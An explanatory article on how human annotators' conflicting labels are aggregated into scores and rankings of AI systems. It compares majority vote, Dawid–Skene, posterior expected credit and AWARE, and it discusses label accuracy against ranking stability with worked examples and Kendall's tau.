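# Label accuracy and ranking stability as separate goals when human labels are aggregated to compare AI systems

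## From human labels to a ranking of systems

Human evaluation of AI systems means asking people to judge what the systems produce and ranking the systems by those judgements. A team collects translations, summaries or chatbot answers from several systems and has several people label each one, for example as acceptable or not, or on a scale. The team then uses the labels to calculate a score for each system. Such rankings help a company decide which model to release and whether a new version improves on the old one. The labellers disagree, often for good reasons. One may be stricter than another, know more about the subject, or read the instructions differently. The ranking therefore depends on who did the labelling and on the rule that turns their conflicting labels into scores.

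An aggregation method turns human labels into a ranking of AI systems. One way to judge a method is by how often it assigns the right label to an output. Another is by whether its ranking would stay the same if a few of the annotators had not taken part. A method can do better on one of these measures and worse on the other, so anyone producing a ranking needs to know which matters for their purpose.

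Annotators can disagree about most of the responses they label. In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) analysed human judgements from MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. The data cover 65 annotators and 960 responses from six systems. Each response received roughly seven judgements, each using one of three possible labels. Annotators were unanimous on only 16.6% of the responses, and two people labelling the same response agreed 53% of the time.

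### Eight answers and five annotators

An item is one thing to label, usually one system's output for one input. An annotator, also called a "rater" or "assessor", is a person who labels items. Suppose systems A and B each answer the same four questions. Each of five annotators labels all eight answers, writing 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. The last column holds the majority vote, the label that most annotators chose.

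| Item | Ann. 1 | Ann. 2 | Ann. 3 | Ann. 4 | Ann. 5 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of A's four answers end up with a 1, so A scores 0.75. Two of B's four answers end up with a 1, so B scores 0.50 and ranks below A.

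A's first place is unstable. Items A2, A3 and B3 were each decided by three votes to two, so their labels would flip if one annotator in the majority changed their vote. Dropping annotators can also change the ranking. The five annotators can form ten panels of three. A ranks first with five of these panels, B ranks first with three, and the two systems tie with the other two. With only annotators 2, 4 and 5, for example, B wins by 0.75 to 0.25.

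None of this settles whether A deserves to be first. To judge that, we have to assume that each answer has a true label, usually called a latent label. Nobody observes it directly, and the five votes are only evidence of it. Bonagiri and colleagues treat it as a level of correctness (incorrect, partly correct or correct, for example) and assume that each annotator reports it with a personal pattern of error, so that a strict annotator tends to mark good answers down. It is easier to accept that a true label exists for an arithmetic problem than for whether a joke is offensive. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) avoids this difficulty by defining the true label as the one that a majority of the whole population of crowdworkers would choose. Under that definition, the latent label depends on the population, so the same answer might have a different label in another population.

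### Four things to measure

Suppose a trusted specialist reviews the eight answers. She rejects A3 and accepts A4, against the majority both times, and agrees with all the other labels. Majority vote therefore gets six of the eight labels right. A's true score is still 0.75 because the two mistakes cancel, so the ranking is correct.

If she had rejected A2 and A3 instead, majority vote would still have six of the eight labels right, but A's true score would be 0.25 and B should rank first.

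| Criterion | What it compares | What it needs | Specialist corrects A3 and A4 | Specialist corrects A2 and A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | Aggregated labels with latent labels | Trusted labels | 75% | 75% |
| Score error (mean square) | Estimated scores with true scores | Trusted scores | 0 | 0.125 |
| Ranking accuracy | Estimated ranking with true ranking | A trusted ranking | Correct | Reversed |
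| Ranking stability | One ranking with the rankings from other annotators or labels | Repeated or subsampled labels | A stays first in 5 of 10 panels | A stays first in 5 of 10 panels |

The specialist does not affect the last row. To measure stability, a researcher can run the study again or recompute the ranking from random subsets of the existing annotators (annotator subsampling). The other criteria all require a trusted reference, and these are scarce. Jung and Lease (2012), in *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels*, had 1,000 judgements from NIST, the US standards institute, to check their rankings of ten programs that sorted documents into relevant and irrelevant. In a simulation, the researcher invents the latent labels and so knows them exactly. Most evaluations have neither trusted judgements nor known latent labels. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable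 Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, point out that human evaluation is often itself the attempt to establish the ground truth, so there is no higher standard to check it against. They therefore turned to stability, which they defined loosely as the tendency of an evaluation to give the same ranking when repeated.

Stability is easier to measure than accuracy, but a stable ranking can still be wrong. Ranking systems alphabetically would be perfectly stable, yet it wouldn't measure their quality. A more realistic example is a pool of annotators who all favour long answers. Every subset of them will share that preference, so the wordiest system will stay first however the pool is subsampled. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that a more stable ranking can still carry the annotators' shared biases.

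### Kendall's tau

With two systems one can simply count how often the order holds. With more, researchers need a measure of how far two rankings agree, and the usual choice is Kendall's tau. It looks at every pair of systems. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same system ahead and discordant if they put different ones ahead. For n systems, with C concordant and D discordant pairs and no ties,

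τ = (C − D) / N, where N = n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs.

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Six systems make 15 pairs. If two neighbours in the ranking swap places, one pair becomes discordant and 14 stay concordant, so tau is (14 − 1)/15, or 0.867. Tau is the same whether the neighbours are first and second or fifth and sixth, although the difference matters a lot to a buyer choosing the best system. Moving the top system to the bottom reverses five pairs and lowers tau to 0.333.

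*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) shows that, without ties, tau equals twice the share of pairs in the same order, minus one, so it can also be read as a percentage. Fourteen pairs out of 15 is 93.3%, and doubling that and subtracting one gives 0.867 again. The conversion helps with interpreting averages, which can look more impressive than they are. For six systems, tau would average 0.987 over many subsamples if one subsample in ten had a single pair of neighbours in the wrong order and the rest had none.

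Ties call for a variant, tau-b. In the notation of *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which applies it to rankings of language models,

τ_b = (n_c − n_d) / √((n_0 − n_1)(n_0 − n_2)).

Here n_c and n_d are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, n_0 is the number of all pairs, and n_1 and n_2 are the numbers of pairs tied in the first and second rankings. If one ranking of six systems has no ties and the other differs only by tying the top two, tau-b is 14/√(15 × 14), or about 0.966. A tie therefore lowers tau-b much less than a swap does. The Python library SciPy uses an equivalent formula. Tau-b is undefined when either ranking ties every system, because the denominator is then zero. This happens in two of the ten panels in the example above, and for a study of only two systems it is better to report the count.

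In Riley and colleagues' data, professional translators marked errors in machine translations. Riley and colleagues ranked the systems from each translator's labels alone, then used tau to compare the rankings of translators who had worked on the same documents. For English to German, with 15 systems, tau averaged 0.69 over all the shared documents, so two translators put roughly 85% of the system pairs in the same order (leaving ties aside). For English to Chinese, with 13 systems, tau averaged 0.85, or about 93% of pairs. On single documents, however, tau was higher for German (0.40) than for Chinese (0.29). The Chinese translators agreed less about individual documents but more about which systems were better overall, so agreement about the items is a poor guide to agreement about the ranking.

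Two sets of scores can also correlate closely while ranking the systems differently. In one test, Jung and Lease used no human labels. They merged the ten classifiers' outputs into a substitute answer key and scored each classifier against it. For recall, the share of relevant documents that a classifier finds, these scores had a correlation of 0.99 with those based on the NIST judgements, but Kendall's tau between the two rankings was only 0.72. One very bad classifier probably accounts for much of the difference. Its recall was 0.14, while the other nine had recalls between 0.75 and 0.91. An outlier that far from the rest can produce a high correlation even if the two sets of scores put the other classifiers in a different order.

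### What one label can change

In the example with A and B, the annotators labelled each system's outputs separately, which is called absolute labelling. Flipping the label of A2 changes A's score by one item's worth and does not change B's. The translators in Riley and colleagues' study also saw one system's translation at a time, but they marked errors, and a formula turned the marks into a score.

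Many benchmarks for classifiers use a shared answer key instead. Annotators say what each input, such as a photograph, shows. Their merged label becomes the answer key for that input, and every classifier's prediction counts as right or wrong against it. Dorner and Hardt list well-known test sets with merged labels, including ImageNet for images and MNLI for language. Each item is an input that all the systems share, so its label affects all of their scores at once.

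Dorner and Hardt use a gap indicator to describe how flipping a label affects the comparison of two classifiers when labels have two possible values. For each item, the indicator is +1 if only the better classifier matches the label, −1 if only the worse one does, and 0 if both give the same answer. Its average over all items is the difference in accuracy. Flipping a label on which the classifiers agree changes both accuracies equally, so the difference changes only when they disagree. In that case, the indicator switches between +1 and −1, and the difference changes by 2/n, where n is the number of items.

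Suppose two classifiers disagree on 40 of the 1,000 items in a test set, and the labels favour one classifier on 22 of those items and the other on 18. The remaining 960 labels could all be wrong without affecting the ranking. Among the 40, flipping two of the labels that favour the leader would produce a tie, and flipping three would reverse the ranking. Under absolute labelling, erasing a four-item lead would take four flips.

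Label errors in a shared answer key are common enough to matter when systems are compared. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten popular test sets, and about 6% in ImageNet's validation set, based on crowdworkers' checks of labels flagged by an algorithm. Correcting or removing the bad labels did not change the models' relative rankings. However, a 6% rise in the prevalence of mislabelled examples would put ResNet-18, a small image classifier, ahead of the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, because larger models were more likely to reproduce the systematic mistakes in the original labels. To judge how label errors affect a ranking, one therefore needs to know which systems benefit from them as well as how many there are.

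A third format is pairwise comparison, in which the annotator sees two systems' responses to the same prompt and picks the better one instead of labeling each response. Each vote therefore counts for one system and against the other. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) explains that today's language model leaderboards generally use this format and commonly turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a skill score, and the probability that one system beats another depends on the difference between their scores.

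The format itself may affect stability. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared rankings from five annotators with rankings from the four who remained after one was removed. The average Spearman correlation, another measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.975 for pairwise choices and 0.953 for ratings of single items. However, the study ranked items by aesthetic quality. Rankings of systems average over many items, so the difference may not carry over.

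Researchers sometimes convert human judgements from one format to another. Bonagiri and colleagues converted MT-Bench's pairwise judgements by counting a win as correct, a tie as partly correct and a loss as incorrect. A response's label then depends partly on the response it was compared with, although a true label is supposed to belong to the response itself. Across the six versions of the conversion they tried, the systems in third to sixth place kept their ranks, but GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, which were almost level at the top, changed places when a tie counted as a win.

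### Labels or rankings?

An aggregation method can be judged by the labels it recovers or by the ranking it yields. The traditional procedure, which Jung and Lease call "combine and score", is to merge the labels first and then score the systems. They consider it practical because specialists in label aggregation can work on producing the best possible labels, which evaluators can then use as if experts had supplied them. This works well as long as better labels bring better rankings. Jung and Lease checked this for seven merging methods and found a correlation of 0.64 between label quality and ranking agreement when they measured both by recall, but only 0.22 when they used accuracy. The lower figure is weak evidence against the procedure because the seven methods barely differed in accuracy, ranging only from 0.676 to 0.692.

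Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, had an early alternative to merging labels. In *How to Robustly Combine Judgements from Crowd Assessors with AWARE?*, Ferrante, Ferro and Maistro compute each system's performance separately from each assessor's labels and then combine the results. Ferrante, Ferro and Piazzon (2020) add supervision to this approach in *s-AWARE*. The goal in both versions is to optimise the final performance measure, and the labels are only a means to it.

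Riley and colleagues then used stability to compare ways of organising a study, such as how to divide the items among the annotators. STABLEVAL, which Bonagiri and colleagues published in May 2026, made ranking stability an explicit objective for the aggregation method. They define stability as the average tau-b between the ranking from all the annotators and the rankings from random subsets of a fixed size. In their tests, the method with the lowest score error in simulations came second for stability on the MT-Bench judgements.

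## Turning many labels into system scores

A ranking needs one number per system. Most methods give each item a credit, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and average each system's credits. They differ in how they turn conflicting labels into a credit. AWARE instead scores the systems before it combines anything.

A single item can show how far the methods differ. Three annotators judge whether an answer is correct. One gives the right label 90% of the time and the other two each do so 60% of the time, whether or not the answer is correct. Half of the answers are correct. The most accurate annotator labels this answer correct, and the other two label it incorrect.

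### Counting votes

Let n_i(c) be the number of annotators who gave item i the label c, and n_i the total number who labelled it. Majority vote picks the label with the largest n_i(c). The answer above loses two votes to one, so its credit is 0.

Ferrante, Ferro and Maistro (2017) break tied votes in *AWARE* by tossing a coin, which brings chance into any ranking based on an even number of annotators. With more than two possible labels, the winning label may not have a majority. If three annotators call an answer incorrect, two partly correct and two correct, the answer gets no credit, although four of the seven found some merit in it.

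Majority vote needs only the labels, not a record of who gave them. It works well when the annotators are about equally good and make their mistakes independently. Three annotators who are each right 70% of the time produce the right majority 78% of the time, and five produce it 84% of the time. When annotators differ in accuracy, the majority can be less accurate than the best annotator. The three in the example also have a mean accuracy of 70%, and their majority is right 79% of the time, but the best of them alone is right 90% of the time. *Peerannot* (Lefort, Charlier and colleagues, 2024) points out that majority vote doesn't estimate annotators' reliability and can't remove poor annotators.

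The vote share keeps the split instead of the winner:

p_i(c) = n_i(c) / n_i.

The example item gets a credit of 1/3. For the eight answers in the previous section, the average vote share is 0.60 for system A and 0.55 for system B, compared with 0.75 and 0.50 under majority vote. A's lead shrinks because two of its three accepted answers won by only one vote.

The vote share still counts every annotator equally, and it is a poor estimate of the proportion of answers that are correct. If annotators are right with probability a, a system whose true score is q has an expected vote share of

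(1 − a) + (2a − 1)q.

For a = 0.7, the average score is 0.3 + 0.4q, so a perfect system would average 0.7 and one that always fails would average 0.3. The systems stay in the same order, but their scores are closer together.

Both counting methods also depend on who labelled which system. If a lenient annotator labels most of A's answers and a strict one most of B's, A gains an advantage unrelated to quality. The simplest way to prevent this is to have each annotator label the same proportion of every system's answers.

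### Dawid–Skene

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a model that estimates each annotator's reliability from the labels alone. The model gives each annotator r a confusion matrix π_r(c, o), which is the probability that r reports label o when the latent label is c. The matrix can show, for example, that a strict annotator rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts only 5% of incorrect ones, a pattern that a single accuracy figure would not show. The model also includes a class prior μ(c), the proportion of all items whose latent label is c.

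If both were known, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each latent label after seeing the votes, called the posterior:

γ_i(c) = μ(c) ∏_r π_r(c, y_ir) / Σ_c′ μ(c′) ∏_r π_r(c′, y_ir).

Here y_ir is the label that annotator r gave item i, and the products run over the annotators who labelled that item. For the example item, the term for "correct" is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072, and the term for "incorrect" is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The posterior probability that the answer is correct is therefore 0.072/(0.072 + 0.018) = 0.8.

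A vote from the accurate annotator multiplies the odds by nine (0.9/0.1), and a vote from one of the others changes them by a factor of only 1.5 (0.6/0.4), so it would take six of the others to outvote her. The result also depends on the prior. If only 20% of all answers were correct, the same three votes would give a probability of 0.5.

In practice nobody knows the confusion matrices. Estimating them requires the latent labels, and estimating the latent labels requires the matrices. The usual way out is expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between the two:

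1. Make a first guess at the latent labels, usually by majority vote.
2. In the M-step, treat the current guess as true and estimate the prior and the matrices from it. The prior μ(c) is the average of γ_i(c) over all items. To estimate π_r(c, o), add up γ_i(c) over the items that annotator r labelled o, and divide by the sum of γ_i(c) over all the items that r labelled.
3. In the E-step, put these estimates into the formula for γ_i(c) to get new probabilities for every item.
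4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the votes, stops rising.
5. Give each item the label with the highest posterior probability.

The last step produces a hard label, which is "correct" for the example item. Hard Dawid–Skene therefore gives the item a credit of 1, while majority vote gives it 0.

With few items, this procedure can assign far too much certainty to its labels. In the previous section's table of eight answers, annotator 1 agrees with the majority every time. If EM starts from the majority labels, the first M-step estimates her error rate as zero. Any latent label that contradicts her then has a probability of zero, so the next E-step assigns her label a probability of one on all eight answers. The procedure then stops, and the other four annotators no longer affect the result.

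A prior on the matrices prevents this. The usual choice is a Dirichlet prior, which amounts to adding α − 1 imaginary labels to each count before dividing in the M-step. Setting α to 2 adds one label to every cell, which raises annotator 1's estimated chance of rejecting an acceptable answer from zero to 1/7. If one label is also added to each class count, the first E-step gives answer A2, which won by three votes to two, a probability of 0.93 instead of 1.

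Dawid–Skene requires a record of who gave each label, and annotators who label some of the same items. If one person labels all of A's answers and another labels all of B's, no method can tell a strict annotator from a weak system. Two annotators are too few even if both label everything. With two possible labels, their votes form four patterns, which give three independent frequencies, but the model has five unknowns (two error rates per annotator and the class prior). Many different settings therefore fit equally well, and the estimate depends on the prior over the parameters or the starting point. With three annotators, there are seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns.

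### Posterior expected credit

Posterior expected credit uses the same posterior but skips the final choice of a label. It averages the credit over all possible labels, weighted by their probabilities:

credit(i) = Σ_c γ_i(c) v(c).

The function v(c) assigns a credit to each label c, for example 0 for incorrect, 0.5 for partly correct and 1 for correct. An answer with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for these labels gets a credit of 0.55. A system's score is the mean credit of its answers.

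| Method | Calculation for the example item | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Two votes to one for "incorrect" | 0 |
| Vote share | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Posterior expected credit | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 | 0.8 |
| Hard Dawid–Skene | 0.8 is above 0.5, so "correct" | 1 |

Bonagiri and colleagues use this method in STABLEVAL. Its estimator is Dawid–Skene with Dirichlet priors and without the final rounding, although they set it apart from Dawid–Skene. The priors are not new. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues describe them in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* as an easy extension of the 1979 model, and Lefort and colleagues list a version from 2014. The Dawid–Skene program in Lefort and colleagues' software library returns the posterior probabilities, so a team can calculate posterior expected credit from its output with one line of code.

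The algorithm printed in the STABLEVAL paper appears to have a misprint in its update for the confusion matrices. The denominator sums over the latent labels, but it should sum over the reported labels so that each row of the matrix adds up to 1.

If the model is right, rounding to the most probable label maximizes the expected number of correct labels, while averaging minimizes the expected squared error in an item's credit. About 80 of 100 items with the same votes as the example would really be correct. Posterior expected credit would award them 80 points in total, and hard Dawid–Skene would award 100.

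It would be natural to conclude that posterior expected credit also gives the more accurate system scores, but this need not follow. Suppose the same three annotators judge two systems with true scores of 0.8 and 0.2, with equally many items each, and the model knows the annotators' error rates. On average the methods would give these scores:

| Method | Better system | Worse system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
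| True score | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Hard Dawid–Skene | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Posterior expected credit | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Majority vote | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Vote share | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

All four methods rank the two systems correctly but understate the gap between their scores, and posterior expected credit understates it more than hard Dawid–Skene does. The cause is the class prior, which describes all the items together, half of which are correct here. It therefore pulls every uncertain item towards the overall average, which is too low for the better system and too high for the worse one. This may help explain why hard Dawid–Skene had the lowest score error in Bonagiri and colleagues' simulations. Estimating a separate prior for each system would remove this effect but would require more items per system.

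The rounding may matter little on real data. On the MT-Bench judgements, hard Dawid–Skene and posterior expected credit gave scores within 0.018 of each other for each of the six systems. Replacing majority vote with posterior expected credit made a much larger difference, raising Vicuna-13B's score from 0.478 to 0.622. All three methods ranked the six systems in the same order.

The posterior also shows which items are uncertain. For 79 of the 960 MT-Bench responses, the most probable label had a probability below 0.7. An evaluator could send those responses to more annotators first.

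Bonagiri and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval for each score by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the system's items at random with replacement 1,000 times and recalculating the average each time. Their algorithm keeps the credits fixed throughout, so the interval reflects uncertainty from the choice of items, but not from errors in the confusion matrices or from the choice of annotators.

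### Scoring first and combining afterwards

All the methods so far produce a credit for each item before they score any system. Ferrante and colleagues call this an "upstream" approach. Their alternative, AWARE, is "downstream". It calculates every system's score separately from each annotator's labels and then takes a weighted average:

S(s) = Σ_k a_k m_k(s).

Here m_k(s) is the score of system s under annotator k's labels, and the weights a_k add up to 1.

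The order of the two steps matters when a score is more complicated than an average of item credits. For example, search systems are often scored by average precision, which rewards a system for placing relevant documents near the top of its list. For each relevant document in the list, one calculates the share of documents up to and including that rank that are relevant. One then adds up these shares and divides by the number of relevant documents in the whole collection.

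In an example from Ferrante and colleagues, the collection contains three relevant documents, and the first and third results in a list of five are relevant. The true average precision is (1 + 2/3)/3, or 0.556.

| Source of the labels | Labels for the five results | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.556 |
| Annotator 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.667 |
| Annotator 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.000 |
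| Annotator 3 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.589 |
| Majority vote | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.000 |
| Mean of the three annotators' scores | | 0.752 |

Majority vote gets only one label wrong, but the score it produces is 80% too high. The mean of the three scores is 35% too high. The same labelling mistake can also affect some systems' scores much more than others'. In another example, one relevant document out of ten has the wrong label. Correcting the label raises a system's average precision from 0.077 to between 0.141 and 0.230, depending on where in the top five the system placed the document.

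For a plain average of labels, the order of averaging makes no difference. In the previous section's example, the five annotators' scores for system A are 0.75, 0.50, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.60. For B they are 0.50, 0.75, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.55. These means equal the vote shares. When every annotator labels every chatbot answer as acceptable or unacceptable, AWARE therefore adds only its weights.

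To set the weights without trusted labels, Ferrante and colleagues compare each annotator with simulated annotators who label at random:

1. Simulate many random annotators of three kinds, who mark 50%, 5% or 95% of the documents as relevant.
2. Score all the systems under the labels of each real and each simulated annotator.
3. Measure how far the real annotator's results are from those of each kind of random annotator, averaging over the simulations.
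4. Give the annotator a weight that grows with the distance to the nearest kind. One variant squares this distance, and another adds up the distances to all three kinds.

The 5% and 95% annotators are included because someone who rejects or accepts almost everything is as uninformative as someone who tosses a coin. Ferrante and colleagues tried five measures of distance. Some compare the scores themselves, for example by root mean square difference, while others, including Kendall's tau, compare only the rankings. An annotator can have one weight throughout or a separate weight for each search topic, bringing the total to 30 versions. In their tests, the versions based on rankings were best at ordering the systems, and those based on scores were best at estimating how well each system performed.

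These weights are useful only when there are a fair number of systems. With two systems and no ties, a real annotator's ranking either matches a random annotator's or reverses it, so Kendall's tau is always 1 or −1. Ferrante and colleagues treat these two values as equally close to random, so every annotator would get the same weight. AWARE also needs each annotator to have labelled a good part of every system's output. If someone has labelled ten of A's answers and two of B's, her labels are a poor basis for comparing A and B.

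The supervised version, s-AWARE, replaces the random annotators with trusted labels. In the thesis *s-AWARE* (2021), Luca Piazzon uses a training set to compare the scores from each annotator's labels with those from the trusted labels, and gives more weight to the annotators who come closer. Ferrante and colleagues kept only two of the five distance measures, Kendall's tau and the root mean square difference, because these had given the best and steadiest results in AWARE. They also found s-AWARE effective when each person judges fewer documents, which is a more realistic setting. The method needs a training set that resembles the items in the actual evaluation.

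### Sparse labels, bad starts and shared biases

A confusion matrix for three possible labels has nine entries, six of which are free to vary because each row adds up to 1. The 65 annotators of MT-Bench therefore have 390 unknowns between them, to be estimated from 6,710 labels, or about 103 per annotator. Bonagiri and colleagues also tested summaries of medical research that only two people had labelled, on a three-level scale. Those two people's labels provide only eight independent frequencies for estimating the model's 14 unknowns. In such cases, the priors and the starting point largely determine the estimates.

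When labels are sparse, estimates of an annotator's accuracy are often too high. In QAGS, a dataset of judgements on whether summary sentences are factually supported, Bonagiri and colleagues estimated accuracies of 0.996 or more for each of the ten best annotators. They took this as a sign that disagreement was limited, but two people judging the same sentence agreed only 77% of the time. The dataset has 2,859 labels from 169 annotators, and an average of 17 each is too few to distinguish an annotator who is right 99.9% of the time from one who is right 90% of the time.

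One remedy is a hierarchical version of Dawid–Skene, which estimates how annotators behave on average and pulls its estimates for those with few labels towards that average. This works when the annotators form one population. Paun and colleagues found it less accurate than plain Dawid–Skene on data from an online game, where a few skilled players had supplied most of the labels and many much weaker players had supplied the rest. Another remedy is to sort annotators into a few groups, with one matrix per group. By Lefort and colleagues' formula, five groups for MT-Bench would need 50 parameters, whereas separate matrices for each annotator have 585 entries.

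A separate problem is that poor initialisation can lead the procedure to swap labels. If an answer can only be correct or incorrect, the model fits the votes equally well after swapping the two latent labels and the rows of every confusion matrix. But every credit x becomes 1 − x, which reverses the ranking of the systems. A sign of this swap is that most annotators appear to be wrong more often than right. On a three-level scale, the procedure could swap just two levels, which is harder to notice.

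Starting EM from majority vote usually prevents the labels from flipping. According to Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, they would probably flip only if more than half of them were wrong at the start. Paun and colleagues instead used a small sample of trusted labels, for example five items per class, to match each latent label to its class. Ferrante and colleagues also tried starting EM by assuming that every annotator is right 90% of the time and that the prior is even. Running EM from both starts and comparing the rankings is an easy check.

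Shared biases are the hardest problem to detect. Dawid–Skene assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, given an item's true label. Under this assumption, an annotator who always gives the same label does no harm, because her vote is equally probable whatever the true label is and so cancels out of the formula. But annotators who make the same mistakes can ruin the result.

Suppose the two weaker annotators in the three-annotator example always give the same label, perhaps because they learned the same faulty rule. Each is still right only 60% of the time, but their shared label is always the majority label. Starting from those majority labels and without a prior, the first M-step estimates that both are 100% accurate. The third annotator, who is right 90% of the time, agrees with them on 58% of items, so her estimated accuracy is 58%. The E-step then assigns probability 1 to the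 pair's labels. Dawid–Skene therefore rates the best annotator as the worst, and posterior expected credit is wrong as well because it is calculated from those label probabilities.

This would not be visible in the fitted model, because agreement between biased annotators produces high confidence as readily as agreement between good ones. On MT-Bench, the most probable label had an average probability of about 0.94, although two annotators agreed only 53% of the time and the best annotator had an estimated accuracy of 0.82. That much confidence might be justified if seven annotators judged independently, but not if they shared a taste for long answers. Bonagiri and colleagues list correlated biases, shared training and social influence among the ways the independence assumption can fail. They also warn that a misapplied model could obscure genuine minority views.

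AWARE's weights do not correct a shared bias, since a consistently biased annotator is still far from random. Trusted labels can expose the bias, and s-AWARE can use them to favour the annotators who are least affected. But if every annotator overrates the same system, any weighted average of their scores will overrate it too.

### Allowing for difficult items

People can also make the same mistakes because some items are hard to judge. Dawid–Skene assumes that an annotator's error rates are the same for every item with the same latent label. Other models give each item a difficulty. GLAD, from 2009, sets the probability that annotator j labels item i correctly to

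1 / (1 + exp(−α_j β_i)),

where α_j is the annotator's ability and β_i is how easy the item is. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with β = 1, but only 55% of the time on one with β = 0.1. Her vote on the hard item is then worth hardly more than a coin toss.

Wullschleger and colleagues replace this product with a difference, as psychologists do when they analyse exams. In their simplest model, the probability of a correct label is 1/(1 + exp(−(θ_j − β_i))), where θ_j is ability and β_i is now difficulty. With two possible labels, an annotator whose ability is 1 would be right only 27% of the time on an item of difficulty 2, so her vote for "correct" would, oddly, count as evidence that the answer is incorrect. In GLAD, a vote from an annotator with positive ability never counts against the label she chose. Wullschleger and colleagues also fit richer models,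 including one with a minimum success rate for guessing and one that combines item difficulty with Dawid–Skene's confusion matrices. Each produces a probability for every label, which an evaluator can put into the formula for posterior expected credit.

These difficulty models recovered labels more consistently than most alternatives across six datasets and gave the best results on four, but their margins over the next-best method were small. On photographs of easily confused animals, they did better than Dawid–Skene only when many annotators labelled at random. Wullschleger and colleagues measured label recovery and did not rank any systems. Their results support trying a difficulty model when many annotators seem careless, but give little reason to replace Dawid–Skene otherwise.

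The models also need many labels, since every item adds at least one unknown. Paun and colleagues could not fit the models to the data from the online game, where a typical item had seven labels but a typical annotator had given only 13.

Item difficulty can also distort a comparison of systems. In GLAD, votes on a hard item carry little weight, so the item's credit stays close to the prior. If a strong system writes long technical answers that few annotators can assess, its score will drop towards the average, while a weak system's score will rise if its answers are equally hard to assess.

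## Why the most accurate labels can give a less stable ranking

Label accuracy counts every mistake equally, no matter which system's output was mislabelled. A ranking depends on the differences between the systems' scores, and therefore on which systems the mistakes favour. One aggregation method can produce more accurate labels than another and still give a ranking that changes more when annotators leave.

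### Mistakes that favour one system

Suppose every output is either correct or incorrect, and a system's true score θ is the proportion of its outputs that are correct. Let t be the proportion of its correct outputs that end up with the label "correct", and f the proportion of its incorrect outputs that do. The system's expected score is then

tθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (t − f)θ.

If t and f are the same for every system, the expected scores of two systems differ by (t − f) times the true difference. Mistakes then shrink the expected gaps between systems but don't change their order, as long as t is larger than f. This may be why considerable disagreement between assessors did little harm to rankings of search systems in several earlier studies that Ferrante and colleagues cite.

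The order can change when t or f differs between systems. Suppose systems C and D each produce 100 outputs, and C gets 60 right while D gets 55 right. Ten of the 200 labels are wrong, and all ten mark a correct output of C as incorrect. The labels are 95% accurate, but C scores 50 and D scores 55. Six such mistakes would still put D ahead, 55 to 54, with 97% of the labels correct.

Suppose instead that every label has a 20% chance of being wrong, whichever system it belongs to. The scores then average 56 for C and 53 for D, and C comes first in about 70% of repeats of the study (counting a tie as half). These labels usually give the right order, even though they are much less accurate than the first set, which always gives the wrong one. Collecting more outputs helps only with random mistakes. With 1,000 outputs per system, C would come first in about 95% of repeats if the mistakes were random,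 but one-sided mistakes at the same rate as before would still put D ahead, by 550 to 500.

Automated metrics, programs that score translations, can make such errors unequally across systems. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) compared a leading metric, XCOMET, with experts' ratings of 15 Chinese-to-English translation systems. An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average expert rating of −5.2 for the system the experts ranked first and −10.2 for the one they ranked last (higher is better). XCOMET's scores for individual translations correlated unusually well with the experts' ratings (0.65), but it ranked the experts' last-place system 12th instead of 15th.

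Von Däniken and colleagues also converted the metric's scores to the experts' scale, which shows how much XCOMET overrated or underrated each system. It underrated the top two systems, one by 0.82 and the other by 0.49. The difference between these errors (0.33) was larger than the gap between the systems (0.21), so their order reversed. Another system, ONLINE-A, was scored almost correctly but fell from sixth to eighth because XCOMET overrated the two systems just behind it. XCOMET is a program, and a panel of people may treat systems more evenly. Checking this would require trusted labels for every system.

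With such labels, an evaluator can also correct the scores. Solving the formula above for θ gives

θ = (score − f) / (t − f).

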